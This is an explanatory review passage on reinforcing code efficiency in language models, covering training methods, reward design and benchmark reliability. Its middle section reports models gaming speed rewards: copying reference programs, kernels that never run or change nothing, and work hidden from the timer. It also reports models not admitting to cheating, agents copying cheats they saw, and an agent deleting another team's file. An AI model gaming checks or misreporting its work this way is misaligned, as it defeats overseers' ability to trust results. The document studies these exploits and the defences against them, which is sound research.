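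Feng and colleagues compared GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, with the leave-one-out method (RLOO), which doesn't. The speed scores in the table are the ones these benchmarks use, and higher is better.

| Method | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf correct | Mercury speed | Mercury correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.0 | 81.4% | 79.2 | 87.5% |
| RLOO | 82.0 | 82.5% | 76.0 | 89.9% |

GRPO produced faster code but fewer correct programs, and its correctness declined later in training. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the division, which enlarges errors in the efficiency score along with real improvements. When they rounded the rewards before using GRPO, correctness held up about as well as with RLOO. Rounding, like coarse steps, removes the smallest differences, so this result somewhat supports Chambon and colleagues' view that steps help by filtering noise.

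The two methods differ little in correctness. The gap is about one problem out of the 109 EvalPerf problems in this comparison and about six out of Mercury's 256.

Chambon and colleagues made two further changes:

- **Length:** They divided each program's contribution to the update by a fixed number of tokens instead of by the length of the answer.
- **Age:** They discarded programs more than 30 updates old to limit the effect of drift in the timings. This raised scores by about 5 per cent.

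### Correctness first, speed second

A model that rarely writes a correct program learns little from a speed reward. Feng and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. In 90 per cent of the pairs, one program was correct and the other wrong; in the other 10 per cent, both were correct but one was faster. In the second stage, they used RLOO with the group-relative speed reward.

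| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf correct | Mercury speed | Mercury correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.5% | 74.8 | 77.2% |
| DPO only | 88.5 | 81.6% | 76.7 | 84.4% |
| RLOO only | 82.0 | 82.5% | 76.0 | 89.9% |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.8 | 84.3% | 79.0 | 90.8% |

The combination scores best in every column. On EvalPerf, nearly all the speed gain came from DPO, and the speed reward mainly added correctness. On Mercury, whose problems are harder, each stage added about two points of speed.

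Feng and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the fastest correct programs that the model had written. Correctness on Mercury rose from 77.2 to 83.2 per cent, but the speed score fell from 74.8 to 66.4. They attribute this to the model's few correct answers to hard problems, which are mostly brute force, so the model learns a slow method from even the fastest of them. Du and colleagues also found that efficiency gains from supervised fine-tuning and DPO soon level off. With both methods, the model trains on a fixed collection of programs, while in reinforcement learning it keeps writing new ones, including faster ones.

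Feng and colleagues' results don't show that correctness has to come first, because they never tried the reverse order. Some evidence for putting correctness first comes from making half of the preference pairs about speed. After reinforcement learning, the resulting model was less correct on both benchmarks and faster on only one.

A separate stage seems less necessary for a model that already solves about half of the problems. Chambon and colleagues first taught their Qwen models to reason with supervised examples, then applied the single bar from the first step of reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 46.1 per cent on the original tests, against 49.2 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. After 10,000 steps the two were about level, at 55.7 and 54.8 per cent, and the p50 score of the model trained with the bar had risen from 23.4 to 39.6 per cent.

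Weaker models need more preparation before reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, their model ended at 8.5 per cent correct on TritonBench-G instead of 33.2 per cent. Jing and colleagues also skipped it, starting from a model that solved only 11 per cent of tasks, but their reward gave failed programs credit for compiling and running.

### Screening rewards before training

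A designer can combine many speed measures, thresholds and reward formulas, and testing each one means a full training run. Chambon and colleagues built a simulator to discard the worst combinations first. It replaced the model's programs with human solutions whose correctness and running times were already known, and worked in three steps:

1. Draw samples of human solutions, from weak to strong.
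2. Compute the reward that each sample would earn under the proposed rule.
3. Plot the success rate against the quality of the sample.

With a useful rule, the success rate climbs steadily as solutions improve. A rate that stays near zero means the rule is too strict to learn from, and a rate that is high from the start means weak solutions already pass.

Chambon and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with some of the rules and compared the results with the simulator's predictions. The further a rule's curve was from a straight diagonal, the lower the trained model's p30 score, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Noise in the curve did not predict the score. The simulator is therefore useful for rejecting bad rules, but it can't show how a model will change during training. It also needs a large set of human solutions with reliable timings.

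### The cost of training for speed

Most of the extra training time comes from running the large tests. In Chambon and colleagues' experiments, adding the single bar to those tests changed the time by less than 5 per cent. Ranking a program against stored human times takes almost no computation once the program has run.

To keep the runs equal in length, they stopped the single-bar training of Qwen 2.5 7B after 7,000 steps and compared the result with 10,000 steps of correctness-only training on the original tests. The two models were equally correct, but 17.6 per cent of the single-bar model's programs met the p30 standard, compared with 7.7 per cent of the correctness-only model's. Jing and colleagues report a similarly small overhead for RLPF, which took 597 processor-hours, 8 per cent more than the 553 for correctness-only training.

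These figures exclude the preparation work, which for Chambon and colleagues included building the tests and isolating the machines. Jing and colleagues needed a baseline and an expert solution for each of their 1,413 training tasks. Much of this work can be reused for later models, but it has to be repeated for a new kind of task.

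## How models game a reward for speed

Adding running time to a pass/fail reward makes the reward depend on speed, but only through a proxy for how fast the program will run for its users. The proxy is the time recorded on a limited set of inputs by a test harness, the software that runs and times programs. A model can lower the recorded time by writing faster code or by interfering with the measurement, which resembles the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

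An exploit can also earn more under a speed reward than under a pass/fail reward, where it earns no more than a correct program does. A reward that grows with measured speed may have no upper limit, so a false measurement can earn many times as much as a real speedup.

### Speed rewards for GPU code

Researchers have rewarded speed most directly for kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU applies a kernel to thousands of pieces of data at once, for instance to multiply two matrices. AI models spend most of their computing time running kernels, so faster kernels make the models cheaper to train and run.

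Much of this work uses KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a correct reference program written with PyTorch, a library that has its own well-tuned kernels. The model has to write a faster replacement that contains new kernels, and the harness compares the two programs' outputs and times both. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B on 180 of these tasks with the score

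score = 0.3 + reference time / new time if the output is correct, and 0 otherwise

A correct program as fast as the reference scores 1.3, and one twice as fast scores 2.3. Of 100 other tasks, the model solved 82 at least once in 16 attempts, up from 56. The average speed of its best programs rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times the reference speed, with unsolved tasks counted as zero.

### Kinds of exploit

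The simplest exploit is to reuse the reference program that comes with the task. In early experiments with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues often saw programs that copied the reference or fell back on it when the new kernel failed. Such a program gives the right output at about the reference's speed.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of exploit. In three, no new kernel runs because the program calls the standard PyTorch operation, defines a kernel but never uses it, or places the kernel in a branch that never executes. In the other three, a kernel runs but only copies data unchanged, does arithmetic that changes nothing, or computes a result that the program ignores.

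A program that interferes with its timing can look faster than any legitimate one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CUDA-L1* that 82 of their model's 250 programs did work that the harness's timer didn't measure. The average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Other programs delayed the computation until after the timer stopped, shrank the problem, or returned stored results from earlier inputs. A few stored results passed because the correctness check tolerates small numerical differences.

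Some flaws in a test harness reward mistakes as well as tricks. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench could give a new kernel memory that still held the correct answer from the reference run. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, whether or not the model had learned to rely on this.

The two studies that report how often exploits occur count different things. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python, and counts a program as an exploit if none of its new kernels runs. It also tests AutoTriton, an earlier model trained only for correctness.

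| Model and tasks | Exploit counted | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1, first version, all tasks | Work outside the timing | 32.8% |
| Dr. Kernel 14B, start of reinforcement learning, sequences of operations | No new kernel runs | about 20% |
| Dr. Kernel 14B, later in training, same tasks | No new kernel runs | about 3% |
| Dr. Kernel 14B, single operations | No new kernel runs | 1.7% |
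| AutoTriton, single operations | No new kernel runs | about 10% |

At that point the model had only learned to imitate kernels written by GPT-5, so the speed reward did not cause the 20 per cent. Some of these programs may contain an oversight rather than a trick, but training reinforces either kind of program if the harness accepts it.

### Why exploits spread during training

Baronio and colleagues attribute the spread of exploits to the way GRPO compares each program's score with the average of its group. When a model is too weak for a task, its honest attempts all fail and score 0. A program that copies the reference is then probably the only one with a positive score, so it gets a very large advantage.

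To calculate the effect under their score, suppose that one of 16 programs copies the reference and scores 1.3, and that every program that succeeds without cheating is 1.5 times as fast as the reference and scores 1.8. The rest fail.

| Honest successes among 16 | Advantage of the copy | Advantage of each honest success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 | – |
| 3 | +1.20 | +1.88 |
| 8 | +0.36 | +0.94 |
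| 12 | −0.19 | +0.53 |

In this example, training reinforces the copy until at least 11 of the 16 programs are honest successes. Conditions were worse at the start of real training, when copying the reference would have scored more than a typical honest success. Dividing QwQ-32B's average speed by its success rate suggests that its correct programs ran at about 0.7 times the reference's speed, for a score of about 1.0.

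If matching the reference's speed earned no reward, a model would have no incentive to copy the reference. This would not affect timing exploits, which make a program appear faster than the reference.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models software problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to habits learned in training environments that did leak answers. This fits Baronio and colleagues' account, although Gui did not observe the models' training.

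### Lazy optimisation

A model can also follow every rule and speed up only parts of the program that hardly affect its running time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. In one of their examples, the new kernel replaced a simple summation and PyTorch did everything else. The kernel took 0.014 per cent of the program's GPU time, so even removing it would not have made the program noticeably faster. A better program fused several operations into one kernel to avoid moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Its new kernels took 86.15 per cent of the GPU time.

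Lazy optimisation is legitimate work on the easiest part of what is measured. The output is right, the kernel runs and the recorded time is accurate. The reward makes this a sensible choice. Liu and colleagues' basic reward for a correct program is 1 plus its speed-up, so a lazy program earns about 2 at little risk. A fused program 1.3 times as fast earns 2.3 if correct and nothing if wrong. If the lazy program always works, the fused one has to be correct 87 per cent of the time to earn as much on average.

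Training results show the same preference. The share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. On sequences of operations, 30.6 per cent of AutoTriton's programs were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2 per cent were at least 1.2 times as fast.

To counter this, Liu and colleagues used a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. They changed the reward for a correct program to

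R = 1 + min(speed-up, 3) + new kernels' share of GPU time

If the fused program's kernels take 86 per cent of the GPU time, its reward rises from 2.3 to 3.16, and it needs to be correct only 63 per cent of the time to match the lazy one. The researchers also dropped from training every program whose new kernels took less than 30 per cent of the GPU time, and some of those between 30 and 40 per cent. A separate correction had made training more stable but had not raised the share of programs that were 1.2 times as fast. The two profiling measures raised that share substantially. Of the finished 14-billion-parameter model's programs, 49.2 per cent met the lower standard and 25.6 per cent met the higher one.

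The share of GPU time is also a proxy, and a slow kernel takes a larger share than a fast one. Suppose a model replaces the main operation with a poor kernel, so the program runs at 0.8 times the reference's speed and the kernel takes 90 per cent of the GPU time. The reward is 1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, while the lazy program gets only 2.0 despite being faster. The share adds more to the reward than the speed-up here, although Liu and colleagues argue that the speed-up term dominates because the share can't exceed 1. In their experiments, the bonus for GPU share still did more good than harm.

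Leaving an operation to PyTorch can also be the right decision. Liu and colleagues' models mostly left convolutions, a common operation in image processing, to library code that is very hard to outperform. Baronio and colleagues classed similar behaviour as reward hacking and gave zero to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. Their rule prevents lazy optimisation, but it rules out combining a good library kernel with a good new one.

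A stronger reference program removes many of the easy gains. PyTorch's compiler fuses simple operations automatically. When the reference programs were compiled this way, only 1.9 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's programs for sequences of operations were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, and GPT-5's share fell from 28.6 to 3.6 per cent.

### Checks on the code and on what it runs

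A static check examines code without running it. Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to programs containing certain words, including those that Python uses for a fallback. Such a rule takes little compute, but it rejects legitimate programs that use the same words and misses exploits that don't use them. AutoTriton's training required programs to contain the marker that declares a Triton kernel, yet about a tenth of its programs for single operations never ran such a kernel.

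Tehrani and colleagues used a more thorough static check. It starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code refers to, and requires at least one of them to be a kernel. Liu and colleagues instead ran each program and recorded which kernels started. The table applies the two methods, as their developers describe them, to the known exploits.

| Exploit | Following names in the code | Recording what runs |
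|---|---|---|
| Only the standard operation, no new kernel | caught | caught |
| Kernel defined but never used | caught | caught |
| Kernel in a branch that never executes | missed | caught |
| Kernel that changes nothing | missed | missed |
| Kernel whose result the program ignores | missed | missed |
| Working kernel outside the timing | missed | missed |

Profiling would expose a kernel that changes nothing and takes little time. But it could favour a kernel that does a large computation whose result the program ignores, because that computation takes a large share of the running time.

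The check that records what runs has the strongest evidence. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 steps without it, but kept improving when the check was used. The fall in exploits from about 20 to 3 per cent is less conclusive, because the same check penalised exploits in training and counted them. Neither figure includes exploits that the check can't detect.

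Repairing the harness is more direct. Li and colleagues kept the timer running until the program had done all its work and produced a finished result. Baronio and colleagues ran the new kernel before the reference, so that the reference's correct answer wasn't already in memory. Such a repair closes a known gap completely, but someone has to find the gap first, and Li and colleagues write that exploits can't be anticipated before training.

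### Reviewing models and stores of known exploits

Unlike simple rules, a language model can judge whether a kernel does anything useful. Tehrani and colleagues had GPT-5 review each program that passed the static check. Its instructions described the known exploits and included an "unknown" category for new ones. The study doesn't report how many exploits the reviewer caught or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Since the model in training was also a version of GPT-5, the two may overlook the same things.

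Li and colleagues used a reviewing model only when a reward jumped sharply. This saves computation and suits timing exploits, but it misses programs that copy the reference, because they cause no jump. For each review, the system retrieved the three most similar cases from a store of known exploits, which helps catch variations on those exploits but does little to catch new ones. GitHub users detected the programs that postponed their computation.

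The UK's AI Security Institute has used a model in a similar role to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised this monitor several times and compared the results with cheating that people had identified, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Asking the tested model is no substitute, because models did not always admit to breaking the rules, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same work. When a reviewer's judgment determines the reward, training also reinforces any exploit that the reviewer mistakenly passes.

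It is safer to describe past exploits to the reviewer than to the model that writes the code, because a model that sees a cheat may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, and 34 per cent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

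This matters for methods that show a model earlier high-scoring code. Li and colleagues included two earlier programs and their speed scores in their prompts, and favoured fast programs when choosing them. An undetected timing exploit would score very high, so it would probably be chosen as an example. Vaid's agents were not being trained, so the size of the effect in training is unknown, but deleting a detected exploit from the examples is safer than labelling it.

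### Fresh inputs, repeated measurements and caps

Testing on fresh random inputs helps catch programs that return stored answers or finish only part of the computation. Earlier work tested each program on five random inputs, and Li and colleagues raised this to 1,000. A faulty program with a 99 per cent chance of passing each input would pass five in a row 95 per cent of the time, but 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 times.

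Testing on more inputs doesn't catch cheating when the output is correct, as it is for copied references, useless kernels and most timing exploits. It also doesn't help on tasks whose correct answer hardly depends on the input. Tehrani and colleagues found and removed KernelBench problems that a program could solve by filling the output with a constant.

Li and colleagues also timed a program on a second GPU if it appeared more than three times as fast as the reference or more than twice as fast as the previous record. They accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 per cent. This check catches random errors but not timing exploits, which would give the same false result on both GPUs.

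A cap limits the reward from a false measurement. Under Liu and colleagues' basic reward, a false speed-up of 18 would receive 19 without a cap; their cap of 3 reduces this to 4. But in the situation that Baronio and colleagues describe, a cap has no effect if training divides by the group's standard deviation, because a lone success then gets the same advantage whether its reward is 4 or 19. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their cap does reduce the exploit's influence.

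Li and colleagues limited rewards to within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. They also describe normalising rewards within each group. If that step came after the limit, it would undo the limit for a group's only success.

Caps also reduce the reward for real speedups. For one task, Li and colleagues' model replaced multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, with code that scales each row of the other matrix. The new program was 64 times as fast as the reference, but with a cap of 3 it would get no more reward than one that was three times as fast.

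None of these studies tested all its defences separately. Li and colleagues' final programs had an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42, far below the false average of 18, but the result doesn't show which defence contributed most.

### A stronger starting model

If exploits spread because legitimate attempts fail, they should be less common in a model that succeeds more often. Baronio and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter model, which exploited the harness and failed to learn, with QwQ-32B. Tehrani and colleagues chose GPT-5 partly because it could already write working kernels. Fine-tuning raised GPT-5's success rate on a single attempt from 43.7 to 77.0 per cent, and the share of tasks on which it beat PyTorch's compiler from 14.8 to 21.8 per cent.

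A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. QwQ-32B still found exploits, and the six kinds that Tehrani and colleagues list come from work with GPT-5. Baronio and colleagues also tightened their checks, so their experience doesn't show how much difference the model itself made. As tasks get harder, even a strong model will again face some where every honest attempt fails.

### How often current models cheat

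The security company Gray Swan measures cheating in finished models with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures come from press reports on the launch, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

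| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The wide range shows that capable models don't inevitably cheat often. But low rates on one kind of task don't guarantee low rates on another. In AISI's tests of hacking skills in July 2026, according to 茄子, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. These were older models under different rules, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent.

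Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than deceiving a timer. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent achieved the measured goal but harmed the other team, which could also happen with a reward for saving memory or time. But the published cheating rates don't separate tasks that reward speed from other tasks, and they describe models after training, when no reward is reinforcing their behavior.

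Even a low rate of exploits can matter during training. If a model exploits the harness in 0.8 per cent of its programs, 12 per cent of groups of 16 contain at least one exploit. On a task where every other attempt fails, a single undetected exploit receives all the positive credit.

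## Judging whether the trained model writes more efficient code

Even if a model doesn't game its reward, a rising speed reward in training doesn't show that users will get faster programs. Four questions help to judge such a claim:

1. Does the model still solve as many problems as before?
2. Which problems does the speed comparison cover, and what happened on the others?
3. Is the gain larger than the variation between training runs and between sets of problems?
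4. Does the gain hold on other tasks, on other machines and under other scoring rules?

Correctness comes first because a model that fails more hard problems can look faster on the ones that remain.

### Correctness and speed on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench's tests are too short for reliable time limits, so Chambon and colleagues compared models in pairs. For each problem, they took 20 programs from each model and kept the ones that passed. They compared the two models' median programs by total running time and left out ties. A second version compared the models' fastest programs instead. Every comparison was against the same model trained only for correctness on the original tests, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no difference.

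| Model and training | Solved in one attempt | Wins, median program | Wins, fastest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness only, original tests | 44.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correctness only, added tests | 42.1% | 62.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, single bar | 40.6% | 68.5% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness only, original tests | 52.7% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, correctness only, added tests | 51.9% | 72.5% | 52.3% |
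| Qwen 2.5 32B, single bar | 49.1% | 72.9% | 61.9% |
| CWM 32B, correctness only, original tests | 56.4% | – | – |
| CWM 32B, correctness only, added tests | 55.2% | 69.3% | 60.4% |
| CWM 32B, single bar | 53.9% | 82.9% | 66.3% |

The study's highest win rate, 83.0 per cent, came from a version of CWM 32B trained with a time limit instead of a ranking. Its speed tests were the ones that human solutions finish in under half a second on average.

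The choice of baseline makes the speed reward look more effective than it is, because correctness-only training on the added tests already wins 62 to 73 per cent of the median comparisons. The single bar raises that share by 13.6 percentage points for CWM 32B but barely raises it for Qwen 2.5 32B, although it does help Qwen in the comparison of fastest programs.

Training for speed seems to reduce correctness somewhat on this benchmark. CWM 32B lost 2.5 points and the two Qwen models lost 3.6 points each. Chambon and colleagues note that a different set of problems could shift such scores by about 4 points. But both models in each comparison were tested on the same problems, and all 20 speed-trained versions in the study scored below the correctness-only model they were compared with. Part of this pattern could arise if the one correctness-only model used for each comparison group scored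 high by chance. The correctness-only models trained on the added tests also scored lower, so the speed reward caused only part of the loss.

CWM 32B's success rate fell mostly on hard problems, from 29.8 to 25.8 per cent. Given ten attempts at each problem in the whole benchmark, it solved 65.6 per cent, and the model it was compared with solved 66.3 per cent, so it can still solve nearly as many problems, but less reliably. The tests behind these scores also had no time limit, which favours slow programs.

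### Problems left out of the speed comparison

Two models' programs can be compared for speed only on problems that both models solve. Suppose both solve 80 problems and the new model's program is faster on 60 of them, a win rate of 75 per cent. If the old model also solves ten hard problems by brute force and the new one fails them, those ten don't count. Treating them as losses would lower the win rate to 67 per cent.

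Leaving out unsolved problems can also make a new model look worse. If it solves problems that the old model could not, its programs for them may be useful but don't count as wins. Scores such as p50 avoid both effects because they count failed programs too, but they should be reported alongside the p100 score.

Excluding problems that only one model solved can't explain the speed-trained model's advantage on Chambon and colleagues' own 302 test problems. They compared the fastest of 20 programs from a CWM 32B trained for speed with the fastest of 20 from the version trained only for correctness. Neither model solved 39 of the problems, and only one model solved another 12. On 27 others, the two models' speeds were within 1 per cent of each other. The speed-trained model was faster on 200 of the remaining 224. Even if all 12 problems solved by only one model counted as losses for it, its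 win rate would fall only from 89 to 85 per cent.

A win rate also ignores the size of each win. In the test of RLPF by Jing and colleagues, 142 of the trained model's programs beat the baseline, but 27 of those did so by less than 5 per cent. On one family of 19 look-up tasks, 18 programs beat the baseline, yet the average program closed only 1 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the expert's program. Reporting the typical speed-up alongside the win rate would reveal such cases.

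### Variation between runs and between problems

CWM 32B's p50 score on contest problems was 19.7 points higher with the single bar than with correctness-only training on the original tests. Besides the margin of ±1.4 points for each training run, the choice of problems matters, since another sample of 302 could change the score by up to 4.3 points either way. Chambon and colleagues combine the two cautiously:

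margin = √(1.4² + 1.4² + 4.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The gain is about four times this margin. Against correctness-only training on the added tests it is 14.8 points, still three times the margin.

Jing and colleagues report single runs, so we can't estimate how much results vary between runs, but we can use their task-by-task results to check whether the difference between the models could be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The RLPF model beat the baseline on 58 tasks where the correctness-only model did not, while the correctness-only model beat it on 13 where the RLPF model did not. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good at speeding up code, even allowing for some similarity between tasks.

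The difference in correctness is less certain. Of the 54 tasks that only one model solved, RLPF solved 34 and the correctness-only model solved 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

### Other tasks and other machines

RLPF's gain is much smaller on EffiBench-X than on PerfCodeBench. Jing and colleagues tested the trained model on EffiBench-X problems in five languages and compared its programs with the untrained model's on problems that both solved. Running time improved by 3.9 per cent on average, and the trained model's programs were faster on 57.9 per cent of the problems. On PerfCodeBench, the median speed-up among programs that beat the baseline was 4.77.

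Jing and colleagues call the transfer modest and say that it does not establish statistical significance. A win rate of 57.9 per cent differs significantly from 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level, only if there are at least about 150 independent problems. Other versions of the reward gave changes between −2.9 and +1.1 per cent, so 3.9 per cent is not far outside the range that small changes in training produce. The comparison also lacks a model trained only for correctness, so even a real gain could come from training on code in general rather than from the speed reward.

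A difference between the tasks may explain the small transfer. In PerfCodeBench, the model has to improve a slow program, while in EffiBench-X it has to write a new one from a description. Learning to find waste in existing code may be of little use in the second task.

A gain can look more general than it is when a model is tested on problems it has seen before. Rua and colleagues point out that LeetCode problems and many of their fastest solutions are public, so a model may reproduce a fast solution from memory. Chambon and colleagues removed their contest problems from the examples that taught the Qwen models to reason. They could not do this for CWM 32B, whose earlier training included model-written programs for some of the same problems. Qwen 2.5 32B's rise in p50 score from 21.1 to 39.6 per cent is therefore better evidence of a general skill than CWM 32B's similar rise.

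There is less evidence about other machines. To imitate a change in timing conditions, Chambon and colleagues rescaled the stored human times and left the models' times unchanged. The speed-trained CWM 32B stayed ahead of the model trained only for correctness, but its lead varied widely. Its p50 score was 64 per cent higher with the original times, but only about 15 per cent higher when the rescaling made all the models' programs look very fast, because even ordinary programs then ranked high among the human ones.

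Moving to a different machine can change programs' running times by different factors, because one program may benefit more than another from a larger cache or extra cores. Rua and colleagues note this about their own results, which come from a single machine. Timing the same programs on a second kind of processor would test this directly, without further training.

### What the speed-trained model learned

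Chambon and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to classify what made the faster program faster in the 224 pairs from their own test problems. It could classify 174 of them. The table lists the reasons the speed-trained model's programs were faster, each as a share of those 174 pairs.

| Main reason the speed-trained program was faster | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster reading of input or writing of output | 47% |
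| Constant-factor savings, such as tighter loops or stopping early | 34% |
| Refined algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

Most of the wins therefore came from changes that kept the same algorithm. Faster input reading matters in a contest, where each program reads its own data, but it helps little in a function that receives its data from other code. On large inputs, such savings also matter less than switching to an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size.

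In 13 per cent of the pairs, the speed-trained program's running time also grew more slowly with input size than the correctness-only program's. The same was true of the fastest human solutions in 22 per cent of pairs, and of the speed-trained programs in 25 per cent of pairs on hard problems.

The fastest human solution beat the speed-trained model's best program on 153 of 227 problems. Humans won with a better growth rate in 16 per cent of the classified pairs, and the model did so in 7 per cent. The comparison favours humans because their best solution is chosen from about 160 correct submissions per problem, while the model's is chosen from 20 attempts.

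These labels are uncertain. GPT-OSS judged each pair ten times, and Chambon and colleagues kept a pair if it identified the faster program at least three times. Random guessing would keep 95 per cent of pairs. GPT-OSS was right 68 per cent of the time, and only 59 per cent when a human had written one of the programs. Stronger evidence for the labels comes from a manual review of the pairs of model-written programs, which found GPT-OSS's growth-rate labels correct in 94.8 per cent of cases. The unclassified pairs may also contain more of the subtle algorithmic improvements, since a change in how a program reads input is easy to spot.

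The reward partly explains this mix. It depends on how fast a program runs, not on why it is fast, so a model can earn it with whichever improvement is easiest to learn. Chambon and colleagues suggest feedback that identifies algorithmic improvements. Larger inputs would also help where programs' running times grow at different rates.

### Benchmarks with too little work to separate programs

A benchmark can understate a real gain if its tests are too easy. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, examined 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's tests and tested statistically whether the supposedly faster one tended to take less time.

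Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions, or 6.1 per cent, were significantly faster. EvalPerf had the highest share, at 13.6 per cent. Le and colleagues then read the code for 308 of the other tasks. In 99 of them, the supposedly faster solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of these it was identical to the ordinary one. In the remaining 209, it contained a change that should save time, but the tests did not show the difference. For example, one task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple and the faster one uses a hash set, but the longest list in the tests has only six numbers, so there are at most 20 triples to try.

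Le and colleagues used language models to write more demanding tests. These showed a significant difference for 45 to 49 per cent of the 209 tasks, depending on the model that wrote the tests. They also changed how released models compared with the ordinary solutions:

| Model | Significantly faster, original tests | Significantly faster, new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 tasks | 680 or 698 |
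| GPT-4o-mini | 96 tasks | 396 or 402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 tasks | 274 or 262 |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 70 tasks to more than 400, because most of the difference had not shown up on small inputs.

Small test inputs may also hide gains from training. Feng and colleagues reported their gains on EvalPerf and Mercury, where many tasks may barely show an improvement. EffiBench-X extends EffiBench, so if its inputs are as small as EffiBench's, RLPF's 3.9 per cent may understate how well the training transfers. Running the tested programs on larger inputs would show whether it does.

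Benchmarks built on whole software projects have larger workloads but other weaknesses. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* checks GSO, SWE-fficiency and a similar benchmark, SWE-Perf, by applying the expert's change for each of 740 tasks three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's change faster in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 runs |
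|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

On SWE-Perf, the median expert change reduced running time by only 0.03 per cent, so ordinary timing noise could reverse the result. GSO's low figure in the last column instead comes from its standard, which generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 on every selected test. Many changes that reliably speed up the code fall below that on at least one machine.

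Benchmark scores can also fail to show whether a change helps across different inputs. According to *SWE-Opt* (2026), SWE-fficiency measures each task on a single workload. GSO combines several inputs into one score, so a large gain on one input can hide a slowdown on another. *PerfAgent* (2026) adds that SWE-fficiency has no hidden tests, so an agent could tune its change to the workload script alone.

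### How the scoring rule changes a ranking

Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently, even when every timing is accurate, because they score results differently. GSO counts each task as solved or unsolved. SWE-fficiency divides the model's speed-up on each task by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, so a task with ratio t adds 1/t to the denominator. A task on which the model matches the expert adds 1, while a task with the lowest ratio the benchmark allows, 0.001, adds 1,000, which is more than all 498 tasks would add together if the model matched the expert on every one.

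For the eight models on both leaderboards, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5 to 82.8 per cent of the weight in the SWE-fficiency score. The researchers recalculated the scores after raising every ratio below 0.5 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2.

| Model | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency rank with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
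| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
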